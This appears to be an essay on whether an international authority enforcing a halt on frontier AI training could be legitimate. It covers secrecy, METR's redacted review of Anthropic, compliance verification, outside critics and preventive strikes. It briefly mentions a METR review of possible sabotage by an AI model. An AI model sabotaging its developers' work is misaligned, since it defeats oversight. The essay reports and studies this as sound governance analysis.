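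Research methods are the most difficult subject to be open about, because people can't obey a ban without knowing what it covers. The MIRI draft's whitelist of permitted training techniques would be fairly safe to publish, but a secret project would learn what to try first from a detailed list of banned techniques. The authority could instead publish broad categories of banned research and let researchers ask in confidence whether a particular project was allowed. Officials would have to watch for people who submitted dozens of ideas just to find out which were banned.

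Inspection results can be dangerous to publish even when each one looks harmless. If governments tested the inspectors with decoy clusters, and the authority announced that inspectors had found 19 of 20 large ones but only 3 of 20 small ones, a cheater would know to build small clusters. Yet the public needs to know that the inspections have a serious weakness. The authority could publish the overall result, 22 out of 40, and give the breakdown to cleared reviewers. It would be wrong to publish only the result for large clusters.

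Keeping the largest data centres secret would achieve little, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. It is easier to defend secrecy about how investigators find the smaller ones, which Scher and colleagues propose doing through a combination of supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence. An owner who learned that investigators had noticed a site's electricity use might switch to a generator to avoid detection.

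### Telling two governments everything

The MIRI draft requires its technical body to share everything with the United States and China but protect secrets from others. Those two governments would therefore have almost perfect narrow transparency. The arrangement resembles the World Bank's accountability to its biggest donors, which Buchanan and Keohane consider morally inadequate because the people affected may have no say.

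The International Atomic Energy Agency starts from the opposite rule. Its standard inspection agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons forbids it to share what inspectors learn with any state. The agency may give the information to its board and to staff who need it, but only as far as their work requires. It may publish summaries about a country's nuclear material if the board decides to and the countries directly concerned agree. This protects an inspected country better than the draft does, but it is not a model of broad transparency, because a country can block a summary that would embarrass it.

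Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. They accept this drawback because the United States and China would not trust anyone to filter the evidence. That distrust is a good reason to give each of them the raw data on the other's sites, but a weaker reason to give both of them the raw data on sites in a third country such as Belgium. For third countries, the technical body could send the same findings to every party and release the underlying data to a government that gave a specific reason for suspicion.

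The draft requires more openness about the use of force. A government that takes a Protective Action, such as bombing a data centre, must publish its reasons. But if it says that an informant and satellite images revealed a forbidden training run, outsiders can check only whether those reasons would justify an attack under the treaty. They cannot check whether the run existed, and the attack may have destroyed the evidence.

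A digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a file, could help. Anyone who later sees the file can repeat the calculation, and the slightest change to the file gives a different number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. The attacker could therefore publish the fingerprint of its evidence just before the strike without warning the target, then show the evidence to a tribunal afterwards. The tribunal could confirm that nobody had invented or altered the evidence after the strike. It would still have to judge whether the evidence was sound, because mistaken evidence, such as the intelligence about Iraq's weapons, would also match its fingerprint.

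### A public refusal without a reason

The three bodies in Buterin's signature scheme would hold far fewer secrets, because they would not need to know what any laboratory was doing. If the signatures had to appear on a blockchain, anyone could see from the record which body had failed to sign, but not whether it had refused, missed the deadline or lost its key.

That is too little for public justification. A body that refuses to sign could be required to publish a notice within a day, describing the danger in general terms and what would persuade it to sign again. It would sometimes need to withhold details. If an AI had found a flaw in the software that runs power grids, a full explanation would teach attackers to use it. The body could announce that an AI had gained unauthorised access to critical infrastructure, give the technical details to grid operators, and publish the rest once they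 had fixed the flaw.

The bodies also need to justify signing when there is reason to refuse. If they renewed permission the week after such an incident, people who thought the danger had grown would want to know why. If only a body that stopped the hardware had to give reasons, the easiest course would be to sign without explanation.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A recent case shows how much people can learn when only an outsider sees the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the AI company had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions.

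*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

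METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

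Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describe what this left for readers to check:

| METR's conclusion | What readers could examine | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Scores on a combined index of tests, and how the estimate changes with the assumptions | Unpublished evidence behind the overall judgement |
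| AI probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | The estimate and METR's doubts about it | Some of the evidence for ruling out other causes |
| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

Readers could therefore dispute the first conclusion. METR's main analysis of the index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica reports that including other laboratories' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Readers were much less able to dispute the third conclusion, which matters most for predicting what happens next. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

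Access still revealed something the public could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was already large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

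The public wording was technically true but hid how close the figure was to two. A halt authority could mislead people in the same way. If it measured a training run at 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP with a possible error of 6%, it could announce that the run had stayed below the limit of 10²⁴, although the true figure might have been 1.03 × 10²⁴. It should publish the measurement and the margin of error along with the verdict.

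A British House of Commons committee then asked for the unredacted report, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day, in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

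Byrne is right that publication and confidential disclosure need separate justifications. The possible harm from telling every AI developer how to go faster is much greater than the harm from telling a few members of parliament. Anthropic is a private company and does not claim a right to rule, so the Complex Standard does not apply to it directly. But a halt authority that gave a legislature the same answer as Anthropic would block the democratic channel of accountability.

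The case also shows why the owner of a secret should not decide alone whether it is dangerous. The same training method can be worth money to the company and useful to a reckless rival, and the company gains from secrecy whether or not the method is dangerous. A halt authority would receive many claims from laboratories that their secrets are too dangerous to disclose. An official with no stake in the laboratory should decide which claims to accept and count how many turn out to be purely commercial.

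### Cleared reviewers

A reviewer who can read the redacted text can at least report whether the public version is misleading. METR has done this under different terms. For an earlier review of a report on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. METR had wider access for the November assessment.

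Reviewers of a halt authority should have stronger rights than these. They should be able to publish their conclusions without permission and say they disagree with a redaction, even when they cannot explain why. A tribunal could then settle the disagreement. Anthropic proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. The equivalent for a halt authority would be to bar its officials and the governments under inspection from choosing, paying or dismissing the reviewers.

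Reviewers who hold secrets also become targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. A group holding the world's most dangerous training methods could expect much more determined attacks, including from governments.

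This limits how many people can see the most dangerous material. If committees in 50 parliaments each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. The parliaments could instead elect a small joint committee that would report to all of them. Each parliament would lose some control, but people outside the authority would still see the evidence, and each parliament could help replace them.

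### Delayed release

Some secrets become safe to reveal over time. The authority could publish a record of the Council's debates after two years, when the negotiations were over, and the details of a surprise inspection once nobody could use them to prepare for the next one. It might need to protect an informant's name for a lifetime, and a cluster's location would stay sensitive until its owner moved or dismantled it.

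Training methods are different because a halt would preserve their value. In a normal race, a five-year-old method is usually out of date, but under a halt, a banned method that cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold could be as useful to a secret project after five years as on the first day. The authority might have to keep such a method secret until the halt ended.

Delaying publication also weakens accountability. If an inspector takes bribes to overlook a cluster, publishing the file ten years later won't stop the training run. Late release works best when cleared reviewers can see the file from the start, because officials then know that reviewers can catch misconduct early and that the public may eventually learn of it. Release should be automatic unless the authority persuades the reviewers to extend the secrecy, so that files don't stay closed just because everyone has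 forgotten them.

### Proving compliance without showing secrets

It may be possible to check a training run without learning how it works. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning the warhead's design. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on equipment that measures the object behind an information barrier, so that inspectors see only whether it passes.

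For AI, the laboratory could divide its training run into 1,000 segments and save the model at the start and end of each one. It would give inspectors digital fingerprints of the saved models, the code and the data. The inspectors would choose 60 segments at random and have a sealed computer at the site repeat them. The computer would display only the number of operations and whether the results matched the recorded ones. An American laboratory could pass this test without showing its code to a Chinese inspector.

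The repeats would add about 6% to the cost of the run. The chance of catching at least one falsified segment would be about 95% if the laboratory had falsified 5% of them, but about 26% if it had falsified only five of the thousand. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the computer would have to allow small mismatches, and a dishonest laboratory might try to hide something in them.

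Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer. They could design it together, build several copies and let each side take some apart before the inspectors picked one at random. The test would cover only the run the laboratory declared. It could prove that this run used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but not that the laboratory had no second run elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to look for undeclared chips. Checking for banned techniques would be harder than counting operations, because someone would have to write software that recognises those techniques.

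Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, while governments develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. These mechanisms could allow more safe uses of AI with fewer inspections. They would also reduce the amount of secret information that the authority had to hold, and therefore how much it could leak.

A technical proof can show a sceptical government that a laboratory obeyed the limit, but not that the limit is reasonable, that officials treated a researcher fairly or that the Council had a good reason to refuse an exemption.

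### Whether secrecy can be justified

Buchanan and Keohane's "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency" rests partly on the idea that public discussion can correct the harms of openness. That idea fails for a dangerous training method, because discussion cannot take the method away from a laboratory that has already copied it.

But their other reason, that the public has no remedy for secret decisions, applies more strongly to a halt authority than to a trade body, because a halt authority's secret decisions could end careers or lead to air strikes. The authority can therefore rebut the presumption only for particular pieces of information, not for its conduct as a whole.

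To keep something secret, the authority should have to identify the harm that publication would do, explain why later discussion could not repair that harm, and let independent reviewers see the material. Detailed training methods and the names of informants would usually qualify, but governments' votes and the total number of failed inspections would not, even if that number embarrassed the authority. If the authority fears that the public might misunderstand a finding, it should explain the finding better rather than withhold it.

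As written, the MIRI draft does not do enough to rebut the presumption. There are good reasons to keep some information from the public, but they do not justify letting two governments see everything while denying an independent reviewer chosen by the other parties the right to see any of it. The signature scheme would need much less secrecy, so a notice of reasons and a reviewer for each of the three bodies might be enough.

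With these changes, an authority could keep a training method secret for decades and still meet this part of the standard. It would have to publish how many methods it was keeping secret, who had reviewed those decisions and how often the reviewers had disagreed.

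## Contestation by outside critics

A halt authority would need outsiders to check its figures and raise objections, even if it published everything it safely could. Buchanan and Keohane call their conception of legitimacy "ecological" because an institution's legitimacy, in their view, depends partly on such outsiders, whose interests must not align too closely with its own.

Under the Complex Standard, the authority must give outside critics a real chance to change its goals and its terms of accountability, though they need not get their way. One critic might argue that it should steer companies towards a safe superintelligence instead of preventing one. Another might ask why only the United States and China may judge the inspectors' work. These challenges go further than a complaint that inspectors miss most small clusters and should find more, which accepts both the goal and the judges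 and which most institutions can tolerate.

### Productive uncertainty

Buchanan and Keohane use the term "productive uncertainty" for the pressure on officials who cannot predict what critics will piece together. If an official secretly lets a favoured company train a model above the limit, an energy analyst may notice that a disused warehouse is drawing a lot of power, a trade journalist may have records of a chip shipment with no clear destination, and a former employee may tell a campaign group about unexplained night shifts. None of them could prove anything alone, but together they would have a strong case. The official cannot tell whether they have spoken to one another, or when they might, so granting the favour is risky from the start.

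The risk of discovery grows with the number of critics. If a single group had a 10% chance each year of working out what had happened, the official would have a 59% chance of escaping discovery for five years. With five such groups working independently, the chance would be about 7%. Groups that relied on the same data or the same donor would add much less to the risk.

The MIRI draft would weaken this effect because the authority would track and interview researchers, which would give it a fairly good idea of who could find out what.

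Fear of criticism can also make officials too cautious. If they approve a training run that goes wrong, everyone will know whom to blame, but if they forbid a harmless one that would have led to a new drug, nobody may ever learn what was lost. Some critics therefore need to look for needless refusals as hard as others look for cheating.

### Who could scrutinise a halt

Several groups could do this work, but each lacks something:

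| Critics | Expertise | Independence | Access during a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic scientists | Strong on methods, weaker on the largest models | Good, unless companies or the authority fund them | Published models and small training runs |
| Independent evaluators | Strong on testing models | Depends on who pays them and who lets them in | Potentially very good, but only by permission |
| Campaign groups for and against a halt | Uneven, often better on law and rights | Free of the authority, but committed to a conclusion | Public documents and leaks |
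| Company researchers | The strongest | Weak, because their employers want to resume training | Their own company's records |
| Legislatures | Weak, though they can hire advisers | Good in democracies | Can question their own government, but not the authority |
| UN scientific panel | Strong and broad | Good on paper | Published research |

Campaign groups on opposite sides are useful because each looks for mistakes that the other would rather ignore. A group that wants the halt to continue will search for hidden computing clusters, while one that wants it to end will collect cases in which the authority refused to allow a medical model. Company researchers have an interest in the outcome, but they may still be right, and others can check their arguments.

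Unlike other outside critics, legislatures can cut funds or change the law, but they depend on those critics to tell them what is wrong. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, describes a gap in expertise between AI companies and the governments trying to keep them in check. A halt authority that hired many of the companies' former staff would probably create a similar gap between itself and national legislatures.

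Independent evaluators would have the best chance of closing the gap, but the MIRI draft gives them no role. Officials of the technical body would test new models themselves and could choose whether to give governments a summary. The Director-General may release details to the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That would cover a test showing that models were becoming more dangerous, but not obviously one showing that the limit was stricter than necessary, which is the evidence critics of the halt would want.

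### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a body that could do some of this work. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a yearly report that summarises existing research and is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

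This mandate would let the panel report that alignment methods had improved, but not recommend ending a halt. It also excludes military AI, so the panel could not examine a secret military training run. It gives the panel no right to see confidential files. The panel summarises existing research, so it will have less material once governments have banned some of that research.

The panel has wide but not universal support. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer, the UN chose its members from more than 2,600 candidates. The United Nations recorded 117 votes for appointing them and two against, from Paraguay and the United States. The American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The MIRI draft would give the United States a veto over ending the halt, so the panel's findings could carry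 little weight in Washington, one of the two capitals where they would be most needed.

On 1 July 2026, the panel released its first output, a preliminary report covering seven areas from AI science to human rights. The United Nations (2026) summarises one of the report's main findings as a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

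A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. The panel's report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It warns that AI developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet relies heavily on their evidence. It also notes that "no member endorses every point" without explaining who disagrees about what. These critics are not hostile to the panel, since Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating it, and they say they have found no evidence of capture.

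The last of their complaints would matter a great deal during a halt. If the panel reported a "broad consensus" that large training runs were still too dangerous, governments would need to know whether 39 members agreed or only 25, and whether the rest disputed the evidence or were willing to accept more risk.

The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, calls the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do the same work. Critics can also help design an institution. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel and that this proposal informed the UN's recommendations.

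The panel reports yearly, which is at least fairly quick. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment. A yearly report would suit a halt that governments reviewed every three years, but would come too late for a dispute over a single training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting working groups publish special reports on urgent topics, first as public drafts. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in its session beginning in 2027, and could then give the panel a right to question a halt authority if one existed.

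### A ban that thins out its own critics

A ban on frontier research would gradually remove the people best able to judge whether the ban was still needed. Because the MIRI draft also forbids governments to fund or teach such research, few new specialists could learn the subject. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier AI development probably number in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people to trust with a giant computing budget. If 8% of a group of 150 retired or changed careers each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than 30 would be left after twenty years, and their experience would be twenty years old.

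The remaining experts would have conflicts of interest. Many would have worked for companies that the authority had stopped, and some might own shares that would rise if the halt ended. Others would work for the authority and could lose their jobs. Excluding them all might leave nobody who understood the question. It would be better for an expert from each side to write a joint statement of what they disagreed about and which test might settle it. Outsiders could then see how much of the dispute was about evidence and how much was about acceptable risk.

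Critics could also find it hard to present their case legally. Suppose a former engineer discovers a training method so efficient that the compute limit no longer prevents dangerous training. Publishing the method would prove that the limit fails, but it would also be a crime and might help someone build superintelligence. The draft requires governments to provide a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which would keep the method secret. But the engineer would be giving the evidence to the institution they are criticizing, and perhaps nobody else would hear of it. The authority could be required to pass such reports to the independent reviewers who check its secrets.

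Some expertise would survive a halt and might even grow. The draft does not ban alignment research as such, and researchers could keep studying existing models. Lawyers could judge whether inspectors were treating people fairly, and economists could estimate what the halt was costing, without ever having trained a model. The greatest loss would be in the expertise needed to judge how dangerous the next larger training run would be, which governments would have to do before raising the limit.

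### Critics in authoritarian countries

Productive uncertainty depends on journalists, campaigners and former employees who can speak without going to prison. The United States has many such people, but China allows far less independent reporting and campaigning, and some smaller member states would allow almost none.

Uneven scrutiny by outside critics could mislead the public as well as leave violations undetected. Suppose the United States and China each hide ten clusters, and critics expose four of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones. The public would conclude that only the United States was cheating, and American officials might start to treat their own critics as a national weakness.

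Foreign researchers could fill part of the gap with satellite images and trade records, and exiles could explain what the evidence meant. Inspectors could also make more random visits in countries without a free press. These methods are better at finding buildings than at finding mistreated people. If Chinese police used the research ban as an excuse to imprison a troublesome scientist, satellite images would not show it. Outside critics could therefore hold the authority's headquarters to account much more easily than they could check what some member governments did in its name.

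### What critics could change under the two designs

The MIRI draft gives outsiders one direct way to contest its rules. Researchers and organisations may ask the division that controls research to clarify or change its categories. A university that thought a ban on some technique was too broad could object without its government's help. But the division does not have to reply by any deadline or publish its reasons, and either Council member could veto a change. The right to make requests also covers only the research categories, not the training limits, the inspections or the length of the halt.

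Only governments can use the dispute procedure, which is designed for complaints about other governments and sets no deadline for the technical body or the Council to respond. Outsiders have no right to attend the review conference held every three years, which assesses whether the treaty is achieving its purposes but not whether those purposes are still the right ones. Only the Council could change them.

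The draft's strong protections for whistleblowers may not cover every abuse by the authority itself, because they apply only to reports of treaty breaches or extinction risks. Three cases show how far they might reach:

- An inspector reports that a colleague took a bribe to overlook a hidden cluster. The draft would protect the inspector, because it lists concealed chips among the breaches.
- A clerk reports that an official revealed an informant's name. The draft would protect the clerk too, because it makes such leaks a violation.
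- A scientist reports that the Director-General buried test results showing that the limit could safely rise. The draft might not protect the scientist, because burying the results may breach no article and does not make extinction more likely.

The draft thus gives more protection to people who expose a halt that is too weak than to those who expose one that is needlessly strict. It also protects only disclosures made to the authority or a government, so an employee who went to a newspaper would take a serious risk. If the United States or China punished a whistleblower, it could presumably veto a finding against itself. The treaty could close these gaps by protecting people who disclose any serious abuse by the authority and letting them report it to an independent tribunal.

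Buterin's signature scheme has no procedure for outsiders. Campaigners for a halt would have to persuade only one of the three bodies, but those trying to end one would have to persuade every body that was refusing to sign. If each body held public hearings during a halt, the halt's opponents would at least know which arguments they had to answer.

### What the authority would have to add

Four additions would probably satisfy this part of the standard: a right for affected people to complain, published replies to objections, regular review of the halt's purpose, and funding for independent research. Supporters of a halt could object that open challenge would slow decisions that have to be fast. This is a serious objection to requiring the authority to hear its critics before it acts, but most of what critics need can come after the decision.

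Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and officials imposed and lifted it at their discretion. A duty to hear objections need not have delayed the order, because officials could have heard them while the models were disabled.

The right to complain is the hardest of the four to define, because a halt affects everyone on Earth. Laboratories and researchers who received an order could complain directly to the tribunal. People with a more general complaint, such as patients waiting for a treatment, could act through an organisation with members in several countries. An order would stay in force during the case, so a dangerous training run could not finish before the tribunal ruled. A company might still file hundreds of complaints to exhaust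 the authority's staff, so the tribunal would need the power to combine or dismiss them.

The authority could publish replies to objections within the draft's existing timetable. The Director-General's urgent changes can last thirty days without the Council's approval. The authority could invite objections for the first twenty of those days and publish its answers before the Council voted. It would need to answer each argument only once, however many people sent it. For non-urgent changes, it could take comments before acting, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest.

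A review of the halt's purpose would happen on a fixed date, so it would not slow an emergency order. Outsiders should be able to put questions on its agenda, perhaps with the backing of scientific academies or parliaments in ten member countries. They might ask whether the authority should begin supervising larger training runs, or whether countries outside the Council should help judge it. Members would then have to vote and give their reasons. Companies might stockpile chips and prepare to race whenever they expected a review to end the halt, so the ban should continue until members voted to change it, and any loosening should come in stages.

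Independent research would not delay anything either, but it would preserve some of the knowledge that the ban is meant to contain. The authority can't avoid this risk completely, because its own staff would have to understand banned techniques well enough to recognise them. The treaty could allow a few experts to work outside the authority, in monitored facilities, with independent reviewers checking what they published. A group of 200 experts that lost 8% of its members a year would need 16 newly trained replacements annually.

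The money should not come from a budget that the authority could cut after an unwelcome result. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel draw on pooled contributions, so that no government's money is tied to particular findings. They also recommend that a standing committee decide when members must withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Both rules would suit researchers studying a halt. The funders should also support some people who think the halt is a mistake, since those people would have the strongest reason to look for evidence that it could end.

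## Whether force raises the bar and emergency lowers it

An authority that made these additions might meet every part of the Complex Standard, but a critic could still say that the standard is too lenient for a body that uses force. The authority's supporters could say that it is too strict, because a body preventing a catastrophe deserves more leeway than one regulating trade. Buchanan and Keohane's work gives some support to both views.

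### An assumption about coercion

Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard of legitimacy for global institutions than philosophers set for states. Their reason, given in a footnote to their 2006 paper, is that global institutions "generally do not wield coercive power or claim such strong authority". State-like authority would include the right to use force, keep others from operating in the same domain, and have every rule obeyed.

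A halt authority would claim almost all of this. The signature scheme would stop a laboratory's chips whether or not the laboratory agreed. The MIRI draft gives the authority no army, but it allows members to bomb a data centre. It also bars outsiders from owning AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, so nobody could lawfully run a rival programme under different rules. Because a single defector could defeat the halt, the authority could hardly accept that a laboratory might have stronger reasons to carry on.

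The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Buchanan and Keohane discuss the UN Security Council, which can authorise war. A supporter could conclude that the standard already covers bodies that use force. But a reason that supports a weak claim may not support a stronger one. The benefits an institution provides give a cloud company good reason not to help a laboratory evade an order, but they do not justify killing the laboratory's staff.

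Coercion also removes a safeguard against the authority's mistakes. When an authority can only give people reasons to comply, a laboratory with overwhelming evidence that an order is mistaken can refuse and take the consequences. A laboratory whose chips have been stopped cannot refuse, so a mistaken order does its full damage. An authority that uses force therefore needs to make fewer mistakes and have ways of undoing them, especially when the force is hard to reverse. An engineer's death in an air strike is permanent, whereas the three signing bodies could turn chips back on after a week and compensate their owners.

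### Rules for preventive war

Buchanan and Keohane had already proposed much stricter rules for force in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They define preventive force as military action taken in anticipation of harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Under their scheme, a government that wanted to attack would go through four steps:

1. It signs a contract with a diverse group of states.
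2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body judge the attack afterwards.
3. After the attack, that body examines whether the governments for and against it had told the truth, and whether the attack was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, sanctions fall either on the attackers or on the governments that opposed them.

If the Security Council blocks the attack, the government may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after an attack.

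Powerful states might promise to compensate the victims of an unjustified attack and then refuse to pay. *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests making them put the money in escrow beforehand, an arrangement the United States and Iran used in the 1981 agreements that ended their hostage crisis. An attacker might also try to veto the findings. To prevent this, the Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties as procedural, which means they would need nine of the fifteen members and could not be vetoed.

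The MIRI draft presents an attack on a data centre as self-defence, which may have to be pre-emptive. In most cases, the rules for preventive force are a better comparison. People usually count an attack as imminent once an army has mobilised with apparently aggressive intent, and a supporter could compare a forbidden training run to that. But an army massing at a border has few innocent explanations, whereas a company might train an oversized model just to sell a better chatbot, and even a reckless laboratory probably does not intend to attack anyone.

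Those rules may still permit too much. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that the scheme does not explain how a target could be liable to attack for aggression that others merely expect. Someone is liable, in this sense, if they have done something that makes it not wrong to attack them. A government that joined the treaty and then hosted a forbidden run would at least have broken a promise, while one that never joined would not have done even that. Breaking the promise could make a government liable to lose its chips, but it is much harder to see how it would make the technicians on site liable to be killed.

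### A strike on a suspected data centre

Suppose American satellites find a site that appears to hold 100,000 H100s in a country outside the treaty, and its government refuses to let anyone in. At half of peak speed, the cluster would take about four months to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

Under the 2004 scheme, the United States would already have signed a contract with, say, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Indonesia. It would show the Security Council its heat images, shipping records and an informant's account. Other governments could ask how it knew that the chips were training a new model rather than running an old one for customers. Two weeks of debate would use up about an eighth of the training time. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting usually brings better evidence but makes action harder. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than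 in 1936, but by then the threat was harder to avert.

If Russia vetoed the strike, the United States could ask the coalition of democracies to approve it. If the coalition agreed and American aircraft destroyed the building, reviewers would examine the wreckage and compare it with what each government had said. The United States could face sanctions if the site had been a weather-forecasting centre, and the victims would receive the money in escrow. Russia could face sanctions for its veto if the site had been training a forbidden model.

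Judging the opponents would be hard if nobody attacked. A run with a one in ten chance of causing a disaster ends harmlessly nine times out of ten, so a harmless ending would not prove the opponents right. The reviewers would have to judge governments' claims about the chips and the size of the run, which they could check only if someone gave them access.

The MIRI draft handles the same strike very differently:

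| | 2004 scheme | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Evidence presented to other governments, who must authorise it | Sanctions or similar measures first, except in an emergency; no authorisation needed |
| Public explanation | A case that others can challenge in advance | A statement from the attacker, at the start or once security permits |
| Review | An impartial body | The Executive Council |
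| If the attack was unjustified | Sanctions and compensation | The Council may call for sanctions, require the attacker to give up AI hardware or even recommend Protective Actions |
| If opponents were wrong | Sanctions | No penalty |

The Council's penalties are severe on paper, but the United States could presumably veto a finding against itself. The treaty would need reviewers from outside the Council, whose report neither founder could veto. Denying the attacker a vote would not be enough while the Council had only two members, because China would then be the only judge.

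Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. A treaty can still determine whether other members must tolerate the attack. It could limit the draft's protection against retaliation to cases where other governments had authorised the attack or there was no time to ask them.

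Money in escrow would also affect how sure a government had to be before attacking a site. Suppose the government gains *B* if the attack stops a real forbidden project and loses *F* if the site proves innocent. If *p* is its confidence that the site is guilty, attacking is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*). The government must therefore be more than 50% sure if *F* equals *B*, and more than 90% sure if *F* is nine times *B*.

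The threat of a fine would restrain a government that was using AI as a pretext, but it would barely restrain one that sincerely feared extinction. For that government *B* is almost unlimited, so the confidence it needs to attack falls towards zero. Such a government should therefore have to convince others before it attacks.

Using a coalition of democracies to get around a veto fits a halt less well. The political scientist I. L. Claude, cited in *The Preventive Use of Force*, compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Security Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If the suspected site were in China, the coalition would bypass the veto just when a strike could start a nuclear war. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of such a coalition, partly because China and Russia would see it as hostile. A halt authority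 needs China's cooperation, so it would do better to leave the decision to a panel drawn from all the treaty's members except the accuser and the accused.

### When an emergency might excuse a failing

Buchanan and Keohane's exception for extraordinary circumstances could lower the bar. An institution that fails one or two of the substantive criteria might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, having no institution would be grim enough, and the institution has the means and will to correct the failing.

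Suppose a halt authority keeps relying on member governments that imprison researchers without a fair trial, and so fails the requirement of minimal moral acceptability. Its supporters say that without it, someone will build superintelligence.

The founders would first have to show that there was no alternative. Possible alternatives include national licensing with joint inspections, and the same authority with an independent tribunal. If the founders could have written a tribunal into the treaty, they can't say they had no choice. The exception therefore helps officials struggling to change a bad rule they inherited much more than it helps founders who are still drafting the treaty.

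Human extinction would clearly be grim enough, but people disagree about how likely it is, and Buchanan and Keohane do not say how to discount a grim outcome for the chance that it won't happen. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10–25%. If those figures are roughly right, the condition is surely met. If the chance is one in a million, it probably isn't, and there is no obvious threshold in between.

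An emergency can also excuse an authority's failing only if the failing helps to deal with the emergency. A risk of extinction might excuse stopping a laboratory before hearing its side, but it doesn't excuse trying a researcher without a defence lawyer, since by then the researcher is in custody and the chips are off.

The condition about means and will is probably the hardest to meet. The authority might have enough money for a tribunal but need the agreement of a founder whose own courts were convicting the researchers. Promises would be weak evidence. The authority would be much more convincing if it had already freed some of the prisoners or suspended cooperation with those courts.

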